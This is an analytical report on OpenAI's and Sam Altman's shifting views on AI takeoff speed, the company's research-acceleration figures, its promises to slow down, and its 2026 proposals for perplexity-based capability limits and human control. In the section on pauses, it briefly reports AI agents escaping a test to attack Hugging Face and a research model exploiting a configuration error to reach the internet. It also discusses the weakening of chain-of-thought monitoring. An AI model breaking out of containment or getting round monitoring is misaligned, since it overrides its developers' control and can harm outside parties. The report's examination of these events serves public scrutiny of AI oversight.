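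"A couple of years ago" refers to early 2023, when Altman forecast a slow takeoff and wrote the footnote about the safest quadrant, so he was revising his own published view. He didn't say how much more plausible he now found a fast takeoff, and his statement would be true even if he had only raised the chance from 2% to 5%. VIVE's blog suggested that OpenAI's internal research might explain the change, but Altman gave no reason for it.

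Altman's Reddit answer is consistent with his advice eleven days earlier, reported by Nolan, to expect less. That advice was about when AGI would appear, while the Reddit answer was about how fast AI would improve afterwards.

Altman went further in February 2026 at Express Adda, an interview event in India. "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought," he said, and called this "stressful and anxiety-inducing". This prediction was a substantive change from the year before, when he had only found a fast takeoff more plausible.

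This time Altman also gave a reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. He said the technology OpenAI used internally was speeding up the company's research. OpenAI had recently said its coding model Codex 5.3 had helped develop itself.

In July 2026 Altman said that humanity was "in the singularity", which doesn't specify how fast the takeoff is. ABC News took him to mean that AI had become able to improve itself. But six weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it was still making progress toward recursive self-improvement and admitted that it did not yet know how to get all the way there safely. Altman was either using "singularity" more loosely than ABC News did or claiming more than his company did.

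The Indian Express also quotes a remark from the same podcast that this was one of the "decisive periods where the curve can go one way or another". That is hard to reconcile with having passed an event horizon thirteen months earlier, if an event horizon is a point of no return.

On 1 December 2026, the day after he and Brockman asked for limits on superintelligence, he told an Amazon Web Services conference that progress had sped up sharply during the year. According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), he still expected it to speed up again in 2027.

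### Where does "The Gentle Singularity" fit?

Altman published the June 2025 essay between two remarks in which he leaned towards a faster takeoff. It may be what he had in mind when he mentioned on Reddit writing something about the subject. Yet he did not say in the essay that he had come to think a fast takeoff more plausible. He wrote that a decade's research might be done in a month, which would be fast by almost any definition, and then predicted that living through the change would feel manageable.

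The essay and Altman's remarks before and after it can still describe the same future, because he changed the starting point he counted from. He wrote in the essay that the takeoff had started by June 2025. If superintelligence arrives in early 2028, in line with what he told the Indian summit, the takeoff would last a little over two and a half years, which counts as slow in this report.

In 2023, however, Altman had measured takeoff from the arrival of AGI. By that measure, takeoff hadn't started in February 2026, when he called AGI "pretty close". If AGI arrived at the end of 2026, superintelligence would follow little more than a year later. In 2023 he gave Lex Fridman one year as an example of a short takeoff.

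The same events therefore seem gentler if the takeoff is counted from 2025. Altman may not have intended this, but whether he expects a slow takeoff depends on when he thinks it began.

"Faster than I originally thought" has a similar weakness, because he never said what he originally thought. He might have gone from expecting a ten-year takeoff to expecting a four-year one, which would be a substantial change but still a slow takeoff. The remark is also consistent with what OpenAI wrote in February 2023, when it already expected the final stages to go quickly.

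Altman's remarks in India about readiness are harder to reconcile with the essay. He said that from the laboratories' point of view "the world is not prepared", eight months after writing that the change would probably be manageable. People can cope with something they haven't prepared for, but he had based his optimism on how well they adapt, and in India he gave no sign that they were adapting.

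### The research intern

OpenAI published its main evidence of acceleration, *Research acceleration* (2026), on 6 September 2026. By OpenAI's definition, a research intern is an AI system that does "well-defined" research work while people direct it. Some of that work would keep an experienced human researcher busy for several days. OpenAI judged that it had met its goal of building one and was "making strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system is also meant to work under human supervision.

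Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result. It also pointed out that the qualifiers make the goal easier to meet: the tasks are well defined, a person directs the system, and the work takes days instead of months.

People still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This doesn't refute the claim that OpenAI reached its goal, because an intern may have a supervisor.

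OpenAI also reported how much its researchers used agents, and updated the figures on 18 November in a second report with the same title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running.

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | More than $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 | $23,000 |
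| Agent-workdays | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per calendar day |

The two figures in the last row have different bases. If researchers work five days out of seven, 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day is about eight per human workday.

OpenAI measured how long its agents ran, not what they produced. An agent that spends eight hours on a task and fails adds a full workday to the count, and so does one that spends eight hours on a task a person could do in one hour. These numbers are easy to misread as output. Jungco (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that 3.1 agent-workdays may sound like having three extra researchers, and Kahn (2026) described them in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* as "more than three days of research output".

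A survey in the November report is a better guide to what the agents are worth. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In a separate question, the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power, which suggests a smaller gain of about 1.4 times. Both estimates rest on opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they are far below the gain that eight agent-workdays per human workday might suggest.

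OpenAI qualified some of its other evidence. It noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, which may help explain the record number of experiments per researcher. It expected overall progress to lag behind such measures because the work that agents can't do will take up a larger share of researchers' time. Kahn overstated OpenAI's account in reporting that several teams had stopped holding office hours. OpenAI said that attendance had fallen at several teams and that only one had stopped holding them.

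Whether people or agents had the ideas may matter more than how long the agents ran. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers who pretrained GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its core ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the November report, some pretraining ideas came from conversations with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another had the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

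This is limited interview evidence from one area of research. But if AI starts to supply ideas as well as labour, it will ease a shortage of ideas that extra agent-hours do little to fix.

### Did the agents' independent work get longer?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September 2026, the technologist and writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's figures to argue against a fast takeoff. He found that OpenAI's agents, working without help, had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Even on shorter tasks, the rate was only 86%. He also found that July's results were similar to the average for January to July.

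Extrapolating from other benchmark scores, Naam estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol should manage tasks of about four hours at the same success rate, 16 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents actually managed. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a fast takeoff, had forecast about 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times as long as the agents managed. Naam acknowledged that the tasks weren't the same, but concluded that real research is far harder for AI than the benchmarks suggest.

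OpenAI described the same months differently, writing that success rates had generally risen. Its November figures, which cover March to October, help explain how both accounts can be right. The upper half of this table gives OpenAI's reported figures for unaided success, and the lower half is a rough calculation from them.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
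| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated task length at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Estimated task length at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The calculation assumes that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion. A doubling halved the odds in March but cut them by only 37% in October. The agents had become much better at long tasks, but the length they could handle reliably had barely changed.

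The last row is uncertain because it extrapolates a long way, from tasks of several hours to tasks of 13 minutes. But it is close to what Naam found by other means. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published after OpenAI's November update, he put the task length at 80% success at about 16 minutes, after adjusting it upwards to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Google's comparable figure was about nine minutes. Naam no longer described OpenAI's figure as flat, but said it had grown far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

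Ambiguous instructions may explain why the figure changes so little. If one request in ten is too vague for anyone to carry out correctly, no agent can succeed on more than 90% of requests. Improvements in models would then appear mainly in the results for longer tasks.

The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work researchers delegate. In November, agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. OpenAI warned that month that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to give agents the work that agents do well, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the models. But the September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level work, which would lower the rate.

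The kind of takeoff determines which success rate matters. Naam argued that to improve itself without people, AI would have to reliably complete many research tasks in a row. If each task had an 80% chance of success, ten in a row would all succeed only about 11% of the time. At 50%, they would all succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Agents could do better by checking their work and trying again, but only where they can recognise a mistake.

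A researcher who supervises agents needs much less reliability. An agent that succeeds at a three-hour task half the time saves a lot of work if its failures are quick to spot. Altman's remark in India was about this kind of help, and OpenAI's figures support him to that extent, but they give little support to a takeoff that runs without people. Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he said he could be wrong and that forecasters had often underestimated AI.

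### Is progress itself speeding up?

Faster research should eventually produce faster improvement in the models. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, OpenAI measured the rate of improvement with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that the most advanced models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch estimated a gain of 14 points a year for the period since late 2024.

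That would be a speed-up of about 17%. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the length of benchmark tasks AI can complete doubles with every five points on the index. By that rule, the doubling time would have shortened from 4.3 months to 3.7. The two estimates use different versions of the index and overlapping periods, so even this small difference may not be real.

METR found a larger change at Anthropic. Naam reports METR's estimate that the company's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published on Noahpinion, quotes METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Naam replied that much of the gain came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could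 explain much of it.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute yet because METR relied partly on data that Anthropic has not made public. If METR is right, AI has substantially sped up progress at one leading company, which would support Altman's forecast of a faster takeoff better than anything OpenAI has published about itself.

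## What became of the promise to slow down?

OpenAI expected the last stages of a takeoff to go quickly, and in 2023 it planned to slow down together with its rivals during those stages. It wrote in the planning post that coordination to slow down at critical junctures "will likely be important", because developers might need time to solve alignment, and even if they didn't, society might need time to adapt.

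This is a forecast about what will matter, though it sounds like a promise. OpenAI did not commit to slowing down, and it did not say what a critical juncture was or how to recognise one.

### How binding were the 2023 proposals?

The planning post contains several other ideas for restraint, and OpenAI worded some more firmly than others.

| Idea | How OpenAI worded it | What OpenAI undertook to do |
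|---|---|---|
| Slowing down together at critical junctures | "Will likely be important" | Nothing |
| Independent audits before new releases | "Important" for "efforts like ours" | Discuss audits in more detail later in 2023 |
| Outside review before training begins | "May be important" at some point | Nothing |
| An agreed limit on the growth of computing power for new models | "May be important" at some point | Nothing |
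| Public standards for when to stop a training run | "Important" | Nothing |
| New plans for continuous deployment | "Would" follow if the balance of benefit and harm shifted | Change its plans, with OpenAI judging when |

Only the last row commits OpenAI to act differently, and it concerns releasing models, not training them. OpenAI also reminded readers of an older promise in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The Charter's example of "close" is a better than even chance of success within two years. OpenAI made no similar promise about what it would do if it were ahead.

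Three months later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever described what slowing down might involve. Governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many existing ones, or developers could agree to limit how much the capability of the best systems grows each year. They offered these as two of "many ways" to coordinate, and did not choose between them or suggest a figure for the limit.

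Suppose the most advanced systems gain 14 points a year on a capability index, and developers agree to a limit of seven. Gaining 70 points then takes ten years instead of five. But a yearly limit doesn't depend on whether safety research is keeping up. If researchers need six years to learn how to monitor systems 30 points above today's, developers will reach that level in a little over four years without breaking the agreement.

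The second proposal addressed this weakness. OpenAI thought the world would "likely" need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. For every project above a certain level of capability or computing power, the new agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict deployment. OpenAI wrote that companies "could" begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what such an agency might one day require, but did not say that it would do so itself. Individual countries could then follow.

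The three authors did not want to stop superintelligence altogether. They argued that because its benefits were enormous, it was getting cheaper to build and more and more groups were trying, stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*, took this as a warning that superintelligence was unavoidable. This slightly overstates OpenAI's position, which was that stopping it would be risky and difficult.

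The argument also counts against OpenAI's own proposal, because a developer willing to ignore a ban would presumably ignore a limit on growth too. Both require someone to monitor who is training what. OpenAI said the agency could track computing power and energy use, and leave projects below the threshold alone. This works only as long as dangerous systems need large data centres.

### The promise of 20%

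In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date". Safety research is partly a substitute for slowing down, because the faster researchers learn to control powerful systems, the less time developers have to wait for them.

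The promise was smaller than it sounds because the words "to date" limited it to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then grew 3.7-fold a year, the rate Garrison Lovely's figures imply for computing power used to train AI models, the promised amount would be about 5% of the total after one year and 0.4% after three.

OpenAI apparently did not keep even the smaller promise. Anonymous sources told Fortune in 2024 that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team's computing budget never came close to 20%. They also said that nobody had made clear how to calculate the share, such as whether the team should receive it at once or over four years. Leike complained publicly about the same shortage when he resigned in May 2024, ten months into the four years. Sutskever left that month too, and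 OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

The following January, UNN's *OpenAI is changing course* discussed the loss of OpenAI's safety teams alongside the company's new interest in superintelligence. Asked about such criticism, Altman had replied, "I would point to our track record." OpenAI's record on this promise does little to support that answer. The promise was the most measurable one OpenAI had made, and it failed within a year, before the company faced the pressure it expected near AGI.

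### Two essays without a brake

Altman did not propose slowing down in *Reflections* or *The Gentle Singularity*. In *Reflections*, he repeated OpenAI's case for releasing systems gradually and wrote that the coming years would call for great care, but he did not mention audits, limits on training, or agreements between developers. He came closest in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he recommended solving alignment before distributing superintelligence widely. A company could follow that advice and still build the system as fast as it liked, because the advice is about when to distribute it.

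In *Three Observations*, published between the two, Altman did expect that OpenAI would have to make some unpopular decisions and impose some limitations for safety, but he gave no examples.

OpenAI still had internal rules that could require it to stop developing a model. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed further development only if safeguards brought the model's risk below the highest level, "critical". In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the danger had really changed, and to announce any adjustment. In 2023 it had hoped that developers would slow down together, but the new rule allowed it to be less cautious if one of them didn't.

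### The idea comes back as a question

OpenAI returned to the idea of slowing down in November 2025, in *AI progress and recommendations*. It wrote that safety research could help with global decisions, "like whether the whole field should slow development" to study AI systems more carefully as they came closer to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI took no position on whether the field should slow down, and offered only research that might help others decide.

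Still, OpenAI had become more specific about when to slow down. The 2023 post had not defined "critical junctures", but a reader in 2025 could at least ask whether recursive self-improvement was getting close. OpenAI also wanted the leading laboratories to agree on ways to reduce the pressure to race, and compared shared safety standards to building codes. It wanted little new regulation for systems about as capable as those of the time, but thought that if superintelligence developed unusually fast, it would probably require working closely with the governments of several countries.

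In April 2026 Altman went further, writing in *Our principles* that he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to make sure they had solved serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This was still a forecast, but it now covered OpenAI's own work and not just the field's. He also promised that the company would be open about when, how and why its principles changed. In June he and Pachocki called for an international body able to slow frontier development.

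### Two pauses

As far as the public knows, OpenAI first paused training for safety reasons in the summer of 2026. In July, a swarm of its agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the pause applied to reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

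In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), an interview from 15 September, Altman argued that OpenAI must be willing to pause, slow down or withhold a model until it could make a convincing case that the model was safe. Within a week, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, after tightening its security and cutting off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days by OpenAI's own count, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

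OpenAI used these pauses to find and fix weaknesses, but they hardly affected the speed of takeoff. On OpenAI's own index, its best models were gaining 16.4 points a year. If all progress had stopped for the two pauses' combined 25 days, the company would have lost about one point, and research that didn't involve the paused runs presumably continued.

In 2023, OpenAI had imagined developers slowing down together at a critical juncture, partly to give society time to adapt. In 2026 it stopped alone, after an accident, for as long as the repairs took, which isn't the same as deciding to develop AI more slowly.

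OpenAI may have given up more by deciding not to release a model. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company dropped the launch of Astra's successor in September because the model had done worse in safety tests. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 18 November, so customers waited about seven weeks after the report for a new flagship. That is a noticeable sacrifice when rivals launch new models every few weeks, though not a long delay for research.

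### Calling for a slowdown while automating research

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, between the two pauses. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted the companies' own frameworks to become mandatory rules that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

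Pachocki wrote in the essay that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This is firmer than anything in the planning post or *Governance of superintelligence*, because it commits OpenAI itself to hold back training regardless of what rivals do. The Preparedness Framework had already made the development of the riskiest models depend on safeguards, though since 2025 OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to a rival. The weakness of Pachocki's commitment is that OpenAI decides what is "needed", and he named no test result that would settle the matter.

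Elsewhere in the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the company was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement, which he considered the only way to remain at the frontier. The company believed it could make its models better at mathematical research, for example, but gave this a lower priority because it considered it more urgent to automate AI research, including research on alignment. He had a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue into self-improvement. By his account, self-improvement was now approaching, which OpenAI had named ten months earlier as the time for the whole field to consider slowing down.

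Kahn thought part of the argument was circular. Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other dangerous AI. So his answer to the dangers of powerful AI was to build more of it, while he asked developers in the same essay to hold back.

Pachocki answered this charge by distinguishing what one company should do if the others keep going from what all of them should do together. He wrote that greatly accelerating AI research was not necessarily the right choice for the field as a whole. A country can consistently want every country to disarm while refusing to disarm first. He also argued that progress on safety had often come from general progress. For example, OpenAI could monitor its models' chains of thought only because it had learned to build models that reasoned in words.

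But by his reasoning, OpenAI would pursue the same research programme whether or not its call for restraint succeeds soon. It must automate research to keep up if rivals race, and it still wants an automated researcher to work on alignment if they don't. A slowdown would change how fast OpenAI scales up the results, but he did not say by how much.

The argument also depends on the premise that OpenAI must stay at the frontier. He gave the company's original reason for this, that only a leading laboratory could influence what AGI does to the world. That is plausible, but every other leading laboratory can make the same argument.

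### Altman endorses pacing

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI development. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and wanted outside experts to be able to check AI systems for safety, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Later that month he told the UN Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. In early November he wrote that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress".

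Altman's remarks to the Security Council concerned an earlier stage of development than most of OpenAI's public promises. In 2023, OpenAI promised to reconsider its deployments if they did more harm than good. In November 2025, it wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to control it. A company could have respected both statements while privately training any model it liked. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already restricted the development of its own riskiest models, but in 2026 Altman asked for every developer to make a safety case before training. A check before training matters much more in a fast takeoff, because a system that improves itself inside a laboratory may become dangerous before anyone considers releasing it.

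### The proposal of November 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, on 22 November, Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone" (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). One possible milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which was becoming less reliable. He expected AI to help with such work, but not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining, according to the Free Press Journal. If he is right, the limits would hold developers back, because models would be ready to cross them before the monitoring methods were ready.

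Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman put forward two principles for shared standards:

- Limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers can relax as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable.
- Proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

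The requirement for safeguards develops an idea OpenAI had held since February 2023, that there should be public standards for stopping a training run. The limits relative to people are new, and so is the argument for them, that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman had treated alignment as the problem to solve before people could share superintelligence freely, but he now thought that solving it might not be enough.

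Suppose an aligned superintelligence recommends a new tax system for reasons that would take an economist forty years to follow. People can accept or reject the advice, but they can't judge it. If the advice keeps turning out well, they will probably stop rejecting it, and after a while they will be only formally in charge.

A perfectly aligned system might notice this and protect people's control, if control is what they want, so the argument needs a further premise. That premise could be either that nobody could tell whether such an advanced system was perfectly aligned, or that people should govern themselves even when a machine would do it better. OpenAI's emphasis on human agency suggests the second, but its worries about monitoring would support the first. The choice affects when developers may relax the limits. Better ways of checking alignment would address the worry about trust,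 but they wouldn't help people who want to understand the decisions that govern them.

Altman conceded in a post, which NDTV Profit reproduced, that it was "not a natural position for me to be excited about". He called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

### Can perplexity measure a limit?

OpenAI proposed perplexity, "alongside other evaluations", as the best available basis for the thresholds. A model scores well if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in a text. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and if this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, the scores translate as follows:

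| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI reported at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful chains of thought |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Nothing yet; Pachocki expects new abilities but doesn't know which |

(The typical probability is a geometric mean.) Small differences in the score can therefore correspond to large differences in what a model can do. Exame pointed out that the range in the last row is an extrapolation, not the limit Pachocki wants the industry to adopt.

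Unlike a limit on computing power, which OpenAI had proposed to track in 2023, a limit on perplexity would count improvements in algorithms, at least the ones in pretraining. If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, as Tadepalli estimated, then after three years a fixed limit on computing power would allow training runs that would have needed nearly 16 times as much computing power at the start. A METR employee whom thezvi quotes preferred perplexity for this reason. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called it a natural metric for setting limits.

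Log-perplexity is hard to compare between companies, however, because it is the penalty per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 200. If one company's system splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 300, their models score 0.80 and 0.67. Under a limit of 0.70, only the second company would have to stop. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested measuring the penalty per byte of text instead, which would remove this difference.

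The choice of text also matters. OpenAI's scores come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them without its permission. Microsoft had that permission and used the same tokens, so it could publish a comparable score within days.

A more serious gap is that the limit misses progress made after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same score, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed almost three years of progress, including the first reasoning models. A company that reached the limit could keep its base model where it was and put all its effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI would have to catch this with its "other evaluations", which it didn't specify.

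Perplexity also compares a model with a text rather than a person, so a score of 0.70 doesn't show how far a system exceeds human understanding, which is what the limits relative to people are supposed to control. It may be a reasonable measure for deciding when to check a system's safeguards, but Altman and Brockman would need a different one to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

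### The proposals of 2023 and 2026 compared

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Critical junctures"; inspections above a threshold of capability or computing power | A series of capability thresholds, with no figure for the first |
| Measure | Yearly growth in capability, with no metric; computing power and energy use | Perplexity and other evaluations; at the first threshold, how well people can monitor the models |
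| Enforcer | An international agency, after voluntary steps by companies and countries | In September, auditors, governments or international bodies; in the 30 November post, nobody named |
| Cost to OpenAI | None from these proposals | Pauses of two weeks and 11 days, a shelved release, published scores |

The 2026 proposal uses a threshold instead of a yearly cap, which potentially makes it much stricter. A yearly cap slows developers but never stops them. A threshold lets them move as fast as they like until they reach it, then requires them to stop until they can show that their safeguards work. If nobody finds a way to monitor the next generation of systems, that stop could last for decades.

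OpenAI also came closer to a usable measure. Unlike in 2023, it accepted some disadvantage for the sake of its views, because publishing the scores helped competitors judge where it stood. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company and said that Anthropic had not shared as much.

The last text is weaker on enforcement than the first. In May 2023, Altman and Brockman wanted an authority that could inspect systems and restrict their use. In November 2026, they asked for standards that companies would apply consistently, but did not say who would check. Constantin noted that they also did not explain what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. OpenAI had not abandoned outside enforcement, since Altman and Pachocki had called for it in June and Pachocki again in September, but nothing in the November post shows that the company wanted it.

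### Would OpenAI hold back alone?

Many critics doubted that OpenAI would stop when it mattered. Landymore found it absurd that the head of one of the largest AI laboratories should worry about the speed of AI as though it were someone else's job to act. The Washington Post, as summarised by The Tribune, observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models after calling for a slower pace. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) asked whether an agreement among competitors would last without governments to enforce it.

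OpenAI's defence is that caution puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors are not cautious too. It wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It argued that shared standards would stop careful companies from falling behind.

The defence is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. If OpenAI were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a pause of 11 days would use up about an eighth of its lead. Waiting six months for a new monitoring method would leave it three months behind. So the pauses of 2026 are weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a wait as long as its proposal might require.

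OpenAI's complaint that it can't rely on others is fair, because its rivals were no more firmly committed to slowing down than it was. Anthropic delayed a pretraining run and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, but Amodei had previously called for 60 days. According to thezvi, the company told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that his call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

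Whether shared standards would solve the problem depends on how much each company would gain by racing alone. Suppose two laboratories each value a joint slowdown at 3, a joint race at 1, and slowing down while the other races at 0. If racing alone is worth 2, each will slow down once it trusts the other to do the same, and publishing comparable scores may be enough. If racing alone is worth 4, each will race whatever the other does, and only an enforcer can change the result. OpenAI's November post fits the first case. With hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, the second seems at least as likely, and the inspecting agency proposed in 2023 would have suited it better.

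The pledge at the end of the post applies in both cases. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. In 2023, it had argued that superintelligence would be very hard to stop because so many others were trying to build it. If that is still true, people could lose control to another developer's system even if OpenAI keeps its word. That is presumably why it wanted every leading laboratory to make the same commitment. The pledge would still bind OpenAI if the others refused, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a system surrendered control, and few developers will believe that about their own system.

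OpenAI could make its intentions easier to test without giving up its lead. It could name a score at which it would stop if Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit agreed to stop there too. It could also say what evidence would let it continue. The offer would require nothing of OpenAI unless the others accepted. In March 2023, Scott Alexander suggested that the company specify in advance what would make it change course. By the end of November 2026, it still had not named the first limit.

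## Why did the tone change?

Between OpenAI's first proposals for restraint in 2023 and its return to them in 2026, Altman wrote much more cheerfully about where AI was heading. Observers have attributed this to an anxious public, money, and politics in Washington. He may also have come to believe that things were going well.

### How the wording changed

The table shows how often five groups of words appear in the 2023 planning post and in Altman's two 2025 blog posts, excluding footnotes. The texts range from roughly 1,580 to 1,740 words. The figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words.

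| Words | Planning post, February 2023 | *Reflections*, January 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk" | 7 (4.4) | 0 | 0 |
| "Existential" | 1 (0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| "Safe", "safety" | 7 (4.4) | 3 (1.9) | 1 (0.6) |
| "Misaligned", "misalignment", "alignment" | 4 (2.5) | 1 (0.6) | 4 (2.3) |
| "Abundance", "abundant" | 1 (0.6) | 1 (0.6) | 2 (1.1) |

Altman went from using the word "risk" seven times to not using it at all, a drop too large to ignore. He also rarely wrote about safety, but he mentioned abundance about as often as before. A difference of one or two uses means little, since a single extra sentence would erase it.

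Counting words also ignores their meaning. One of the four alignment words in *The Gentle Singularity* describes social media feeds, and one of the seven uses of "risk" in 2023 is a verb. Altman also warned readers without using any of these words, as when he wrote in June 2025 that whole classes of jobs would go away. *Reflections* is mostly company history, which gave him fewer occasions to discuss danger. The count therefore measures how often he raised the subject and doesn't show how likely he thought a disaster was.

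The most serious statement about risk in each text shows how the tone changed. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it would "operate as if these risks are existential". In *Reflections*, Altman went no further than "the need to act with great care", and in the same sentence he called for "maximizing broad benefit". In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "we do need to solve the safety issues" and warned that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of people, could do a great deal of harm.

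The last of these warnings concerns serious harm that the company can still correct in the next version. If a chatbot gives harmful advice to one in a thousand of its 500 million users, it harms 500,000 people. The 2023 post also warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm to the world", which people might not survive to correct.

Some of the difference comes from where the texts appeared. The planning post stated company policy, and ten people, including several specialists in the dangers of advanced AI, had reviewed drafts of it. Altman published the other two on his personal blog. He thanked a journalist, Josh Tyrangiel, for "sort of prompting" *Reflections*, and named no reviewers for either. A company post that OpenAI published in November 2025 warned of catastrophic risk again.

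But Altman was just as upbeat in a formal setting. In written evidence to the Senate, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he predicted that the good from AI would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude", and he used the word "risk" just once. The venue therefore explains only part of the change in tone.

### An anxious public

James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!* and wants faster technological progress, read *The Gentle Singularity* as a "strategically-timed counternarrative to mounting AI anxiety". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had recently warned that white-collar employment could collapse and unemployment could reach 20%. A Pew survey had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. On this reading, Altman was replying to Amodei when he wrote about new kinds of work.

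Pethokoukis thought Altman was making radical change "feel digestible" by presenting superintelligence as inevitable but incremental. He argued that people stop resisting a future that seems inevitable and unthreatening. He called the essay a serious attempt to inform as well as persuade, and did not accuse Altman of dishonesty.

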